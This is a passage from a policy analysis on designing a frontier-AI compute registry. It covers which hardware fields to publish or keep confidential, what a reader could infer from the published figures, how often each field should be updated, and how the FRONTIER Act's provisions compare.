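| Location | Country | Country and region | Street address, in an offline file |
| Capacity expected in 12 months | Not shown | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Chip orders and power contracts |

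Most of the information in the inspectors' column can stay at Quillmere's or Stonebrook's offices. The address is the main exception, because an inspector who has to ask for it can't make a surprise visit.

### What a reader could work out

Suppose the registry published Quillmere's exact training compute and capacity. Dividing one by the other gives

(7.3 × 10²⁶) ÷ (2.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁶ seconds,

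or about 35 days at full speed. Anyone who learned that the run took 100 days could then work out the utilisation:

35 ÷ 100 = 35%.

The length could easily come out in an interview or a technical report. Quillmere might also have to give it to another government. The EU form would show 100 calendar days and 12 million hardware days, so anyone with access to both sets of records could combine them.

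The regulator can also work out the length of the training run if its form omits it. Dividing 288 million chip-hours by 120,000 chips gives 2,400 hours, or 100 days, assuming every chip worked throughout. This is acceptable in a confidential file and even useful, because an implied utilisation of 80% would suggest a mistake in one of the figures. But anyone who stole a copy of the file could do the same calculation.

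Ranges make the result much less certain for the public. The table assumes that a reader already knows the run took 100 days.

| What the registry publishes | Time at full speed | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compute and exact capacity | 35 days | 35% |
| Exact compute, capacity as a range | 28 to 84 days | 28 to 84% |
| Both as ranges | 12 to 116 days | 12 to 100% |

With both figures as ranges, a rival learns nothing useful, since Meta has already shown that about 40% is possible on a large run.

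The protection is weaker if one of the figures is already public. If Stonebrook had announced that Quillmere was renting all 120,000 chips, a reader would know the capacity exactly, and the range for training compute would imply a utilisation of 14 to 48%. That is still not very informative, but a narrower range might be. A drafter should therefore test the ranges against what companies have already announced.

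A range also reveals more when an entry has just moved into it. If the public page were updated every quarter, readers would know that Quillmere had passed 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s within the past three months. Capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year grows about 35% in a quarter, so they would know the figure to within about 35%. With yearly updates, they would learn little beyond the new range.

### When to update an entry

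McKernon and colleagues chose two reviews a year. They think quarterly reports would put constant pressure on companies without capturing much more that matters for safety, and yearly reports would be out of date by the end of the year. The FRONTIER Act would require a new registration statement every year, or sooner if the information in it changes materially.

Compute capacity still needs quarterly updates because it grows so fast. A developer can take a chip count from its inventory in an afternoon, though the objection to quarterly reports is reasonable for a whole entry, which also describes security and testing.

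Each field can have its own schedule:

- **Training compute:** at registration, and again when further training adds 20%
- **Chips, chip-hours and capacity:** every quarter
- **Planned capacity:** twice a year
- **Provider and emergency contact:** within a week of any change
- **Everything else:** confirmation twice a year

Under the 20% rule, Quillmere would need a new compute figure at about 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. McKernon and colleagues would also require a new entry for any version released two or three years after the first (they give both figures), even if it is no larger, because training methods improve.

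A drafter can't rely on a law's existing update rules to capture hardware changes. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill requires a new public report after a "substantial modification" to a model. It defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights, so Quillmere could double its cluster without having to file a new report.

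### Confidential or open

Under the 2024 proposal, the public would see only the first row of Quillmere's entry, and only approved officials could see the rest. Quillmere would get a digital certificate to show its customers.

McKernon and colleagues argue that a confidential registry would be quicker to set up, because companies would resist it less and lawyers would not have to settle in advance what the government may publish. They also see reduced public scrutiny as an advantage, which is more doubtful. If people outside the agency can't see the entries, they won't notice if it stops checking them. In the Megaspeed case, reporters comparing trade records found that Nvidia's count was incomplete.

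An agency can partly address this problem by publishing figures about its own work, such as the number of late entries, inspections and corrections. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly report to Congress on safety incidents that combines the cases and leaves out names. Figures on inspections would reveal almost nothing about anyone's hardware.

The data-centre bill takes a more open approach and would, according to King & Spalding, make detailed operational information about large sites public. Senator Warner's office (2026) gives a good reason to publish electricity and water figures, since states, localities and residents need accurate numbers to make decisions for their communities. A county board voting on a building permit, for example, could not use figures held in a confidential federal file.

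An open registry therefore suits facts about a building that affect its neighbours, while facts about a model that only a national agency can act on fit better in a confidential one. A country could have both, as long as the public records don't show which model was trained in a building.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Quillmere's cluster draws about 168 megawatts. If the site has no other tenant and its power use is public, a reader who knows the chip type can estimate the cluster's capacity fairly well, so publishing it as a range would protect Quillmere very little. A drafter should check which facility laws apply before choosing the ranges.

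### When to change the fields

The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review its thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. If the largest sites kept growing at their recent rate, they would grow about 11-fold in two years, so a yearly review makes more sense for hardware. McKernon and colleagues also want the hardware questions to change over time, with advice from developers and security experts.

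A registry law should expressly let the agency add a field, remove it or change who can see it, after public notice and comment. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes the July bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Anyone copying clauses from the July text should also check for a newer version. Trahan had released a summary of the revised bill but not its full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

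Some events should trigger a review before the yearly date:

- Congress lets an agency limit compute, as the SAFE AI Act might. The agency would then need more detail on planned capacity and on how companies divide their chips among uses.
- Important models fall below the compute threshold.
- Chip makers introduce a faster number format.
- Someone breaks into the registry or attacks a listed site. The agency should then move the affected fields offline or delete them.
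- A protected fact becomes public anyway, so that restricting access to it no longer helps anyone.
- No official has used a field for two years.

The agency can detect an unused field only if it logs who opened each field and for what decision. The same log would help it catch an official who looks up a company's chips without a reason.
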